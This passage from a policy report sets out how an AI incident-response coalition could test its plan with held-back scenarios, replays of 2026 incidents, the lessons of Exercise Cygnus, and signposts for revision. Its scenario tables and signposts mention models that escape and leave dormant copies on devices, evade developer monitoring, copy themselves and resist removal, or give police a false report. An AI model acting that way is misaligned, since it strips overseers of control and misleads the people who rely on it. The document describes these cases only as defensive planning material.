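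Developers also rehearse on their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

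Curi does not mention any officials taking part. The planning she describes deals mainly with the political aftermath, including how to educate members of Congress who might try to shut AI down. Companies may have good reasons to prepare for that, but such planning does not show whether a developer could reach a cloud company at night or whether a government could issue a valid order. Governments and cloud companies need to take part in the exercises to learn their own roles.

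### Keeping some scenarios back

Rehearsals test whether members can carry out the plan, but they don't reveal what it leaves out, particularly if the same people write the plan and the exercise. A coalition that used a set of scenarios to decide which capabilities it needs can check for omissions by testing the plan on scenarios it held back, just as researchers fit a statistical model to some of their data and test it on the rest.

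Before members draw up the plan, the coordinator sets aside about a quarter of the scenarios. Members choose and fund capabilities based on the rest. Raters who did not work on the plan then open the reserved scenarios, list the capabilities each one needs, and count how many the plan includes. They count only funded capabilities, because otherwise members could pass the test by promising everything.

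Suppose a coalition has 16 scenarios and holds back four to test the plan, one from each threat class. Its members decide in advance that, to pass, the plan must cover at least 80% of all the needs and include every capability that a response would fail without.

| Reserved scenario | Capabilities needed | Already in the plan | Most serious omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents drain accounts at several banks | 10 | 9 | A quick way to reverse payments |
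| A licensed laboratory accidentally releases an organism designed with AI | 8 | 7 | Emergency laboratory inspections |
| An escaped model leaves dormant copies on customers' devices | 12 | 10 | A way to search devices outside data centres (indispensable) |
| An official uses AI to lock rivals out of government systems | 6 | 4 | A court that can act within hours (indispensable) |

The plan covers 30 of the 36 needs, or 83%, which is enough to meet the first condition. It fails the second because it lacks an indispensable capability for each of two scenarios. The coalition would have to add those capabilities or state openly that it is not prepared for such incidents.

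Members can use the same test to compare planning methods. Suppose that spending the same budget on the two threats they considered most likely would have covered 24 of the 36 needs, compared with 30 under the broader plan. The broader plan would then have been worth the extra effort. If the threat-based plan had also covered 30, planning across many threats would have gained them nothing on this measure.

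The choice of reserved scenarios affects how demanding the test is. Because 12 of the 15 American homeland security scenarios involved terrorism, planners who reserved three at random would have had a 48% chance of picking only terrorist attacks. In that case, a plan built from the remaining 12 scenarios would probably have done well on the test without being ready for anything unfamiliar. Reserving a whole threat class makes the test harder and gives a better indication of how well the plan would work against an unexpected threat.

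Members who disagree about threats should also write reserved scenarios for one another. A developer that fears loss of control may unintentionally write a scenario that suits its preferred measures. A government that doubts those measures will look for a case in which they fail. If the measures still work, the government has less reason to object to paying for them, because it wrote the scenario. The developer can test the government's cyber defences in the same way.

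A member could abuse this by writing an impossible scenario to discredit a measure it does not want to fund. To prevent that, an outside panel can reject scenarios that are self-contradictory or depend on things no known technology can do. Scenario writers should also write down beforehand what would count as a successful response, so they cannot raise the standard afterwards.

Once members have seen a reserved scenario and repaired the plan, passing that scenario is no longer evidence that the plan is general. The scenario joins the working set, and somebody has to write a replacement. Writing it and doing the ratings both take time. A shortage of working hours limited the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, so a coalition should set aside time for this test from the start.

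### Replaying the incidents of 2026

Real incidents provide scenarios that no member invented. Three incidents from 2026 would have exposed large gaps in a coalition's plan that contained only six capabilities: blocking accounts, switching off a model's risky functions, preserving agents' records, disconnecting rented machines, ordering a reluctant company to act, and finding out whose agents are attacking.

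| Incident | Needs in the plan | Needs missing from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Find out whose agents are attacking; preserve their records | Pause a developer's internal tests; replace stolen credentials; give investigators a model that will analyse attack code |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | Preserve the agent's records | Search old records for undiscovered incidents; reach an official who can act |
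| False tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police | Preserve the model's records | Detect and correct a false report |

The plan covers four of these ten needs. The American handbook would also have been hard to apply to the second incident, because the Medicare portal was neither an AI system nor created by one.

Hindsight makes this version of the test too easy to pass. Anyone drafting a plan today knows that agents attacked Hugging Face and will include a way to trace them. A fairer test uses the plan that was in force when the incident began. Whenever a developer discloses a new incident, the coordinator can record within two weeks what that plan lacked for handling it.

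Disclosed incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. They include no successful AI-aided biological attack, for example, so members should keep using invented scenarios for disasters that have not happened. Members should also add incidents that outsiders discovered.

### Exercise Cygnus

An exercise can find the right faults and still achieve little if they are not fixed. In October 2016, more than 950 people from across British government, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days rehearsing the response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and recorded 22 detailed lessons. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, found that work on 14 of them was still incomplete in June 2020, months after the pandemic had reached Britain.

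Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. They asked for a new board to make improvements, which it was due to finish by early 2018. The ministerial committee overseeing the board never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials switched to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some witnesses said this planning also helped, by adding about 15,000 staff and improving officials' knowledge of supply chains. Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

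Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. Ministers could have learned more by asking how many lessons had been completed and when the board had last met. Earlier reports also held a warning, because the same weaknesses, including in testing, isolation and hospital capacity, had appeared repeatedly in exercises since 2003.

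The exercise also had faults. It began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the disease at the start. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part. The association representing local councils did not obtain the report until 2020, after another organisation went to court. Earlier in 2016, officials had held a separate exercise on a coronavirus, but nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease. Acting on all 22 lessons would have helped in 2020, but it would not have given the country a mass testing system, which no exercise had tried.

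Hallett's Covid inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. It also recommends that each government publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, and that all the reports be kept in one shared archive, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

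An AI coalition would need to move faster, because the models could change before it finished the action plan. It might allow two weeks for findings and six for a plan, and give every lesson an owner and a deadline. A lesson should count as complete only when the action that failed has succeeded in a new test, not when members have revised a document or formed a committee. Members can then track how many lessons are overdue and how many have come up before.

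### Signposts and adaptive pathways

Even a plan that passes every test will become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the scenarios and ratings whenever the world reaches a signpost agreed in advance. They take the idea from dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues described in 2013. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, what could replace it, and how long the switch would take. They draw the options as lines on a metro map, with stations marking where they could change from one option to another.

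Dutch flood planning shows how this works. Engineers designed the Maeslant barrier, a pair of giant gates that protect Rotterdam from storm surges, to cope with a sea-level rise of about half a metre. Nobody knows when the sea will have risen that far. It would take a century at 5 millimetres a year and 50 years at 10 millimetres.

Suppose a replacement would take 20 years to plan and build. At the slower rate, the sea would rise another 10 centimetres in that time, so work would have to begin once the rise reached 40 centimetres. At the faster rate, work would have to begin at 30 centimetres. Planners who disagree about the future rate can still agree to measure the sea and act on what they find, as long as they track how fast it is rising as well as its height.

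The same reasoning applies to a measure such as blocking criminals' accounts, which stops working once they can download a model as capable as the developer's. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to strengthen their networks, and downloadable models match the best restricted ones after nine months. If the coalition waits to start this work until a restricted model can carry out a dangerous attack, hospitals will be exposed for nine months. The signpost therefore has to be a weaker capability that restricted models reach at least nine months earlier.

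Each signpost should reopen a named part of the plan. Otherwise, a member that lost the argument over the budget could use any news to restart it. The signposts below are examples.

| Signpost | What the coalition reopens |
|---|---|
| An incident resembles none of the scenarios, for example because two developers' agents worked together | The scenario set and the questions used to vary it |
| A model evades its developer's monitoring in more than one in 20 trials | Detection goals, and every duty that depends on that developer's alert |
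| A downloadable model completes a full simulated attack on a company's network | Measures that rely on blocking accounts or withdrawing a model |
| Novices complete a difficult laboratory stage with AI help in a controlled trial | Postponed decisions about DNA screening and vaccines |
| Outside evaluators find that AI progress has doubled in speed since the last review | Every time limit, and the interval between reviews |
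| A member fails the same unannounced test twice, or loses a legal power | The division of duties and the choice of backups |

Members may already have suggested some signposts when they first mapped their disagreements and each side named a finding that would change its estimate. For example, if a sceptical government said it would take loss of control more seriously once a model had copied itself outside a test and resisted removal, the coalition can adopt that event as a signpost. The government will find the event harder to dismiss because it chose the signpost itself.

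As with triggers, an outside evaluator should declare when a signpost has appeared. Members could agree to meet within two weeks of the declaration. If they could not agree on changes by a fixed date, a cautious default would apply, such as treating the developer's monitoring as unreliable and relying on a second source of alerts.

Signposts cover only the changes that members thought to watch for, so a coalition also needs reviews at fixed dates. The Dutch government monitors the sea and also re-examines the main decisions in its flood programme every six years. The American homeland security scenarios were not reviewed this way in practice. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a fixed set from the mid-2000s still shaped the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

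Scenarios become outdated without any obvious failure, because members can keep passing exercises based on them. Comparing the scenarios with recent events reveals the problem. For example, if more than a fifth of the past year's incidents resembled none of the scenarios, members should write new ones even if no signpost has appeared. They can also give every scenario an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping an old one. Because model capabilities change quickly, a coalition would do well to renew or replace its scenarios at least once a year.
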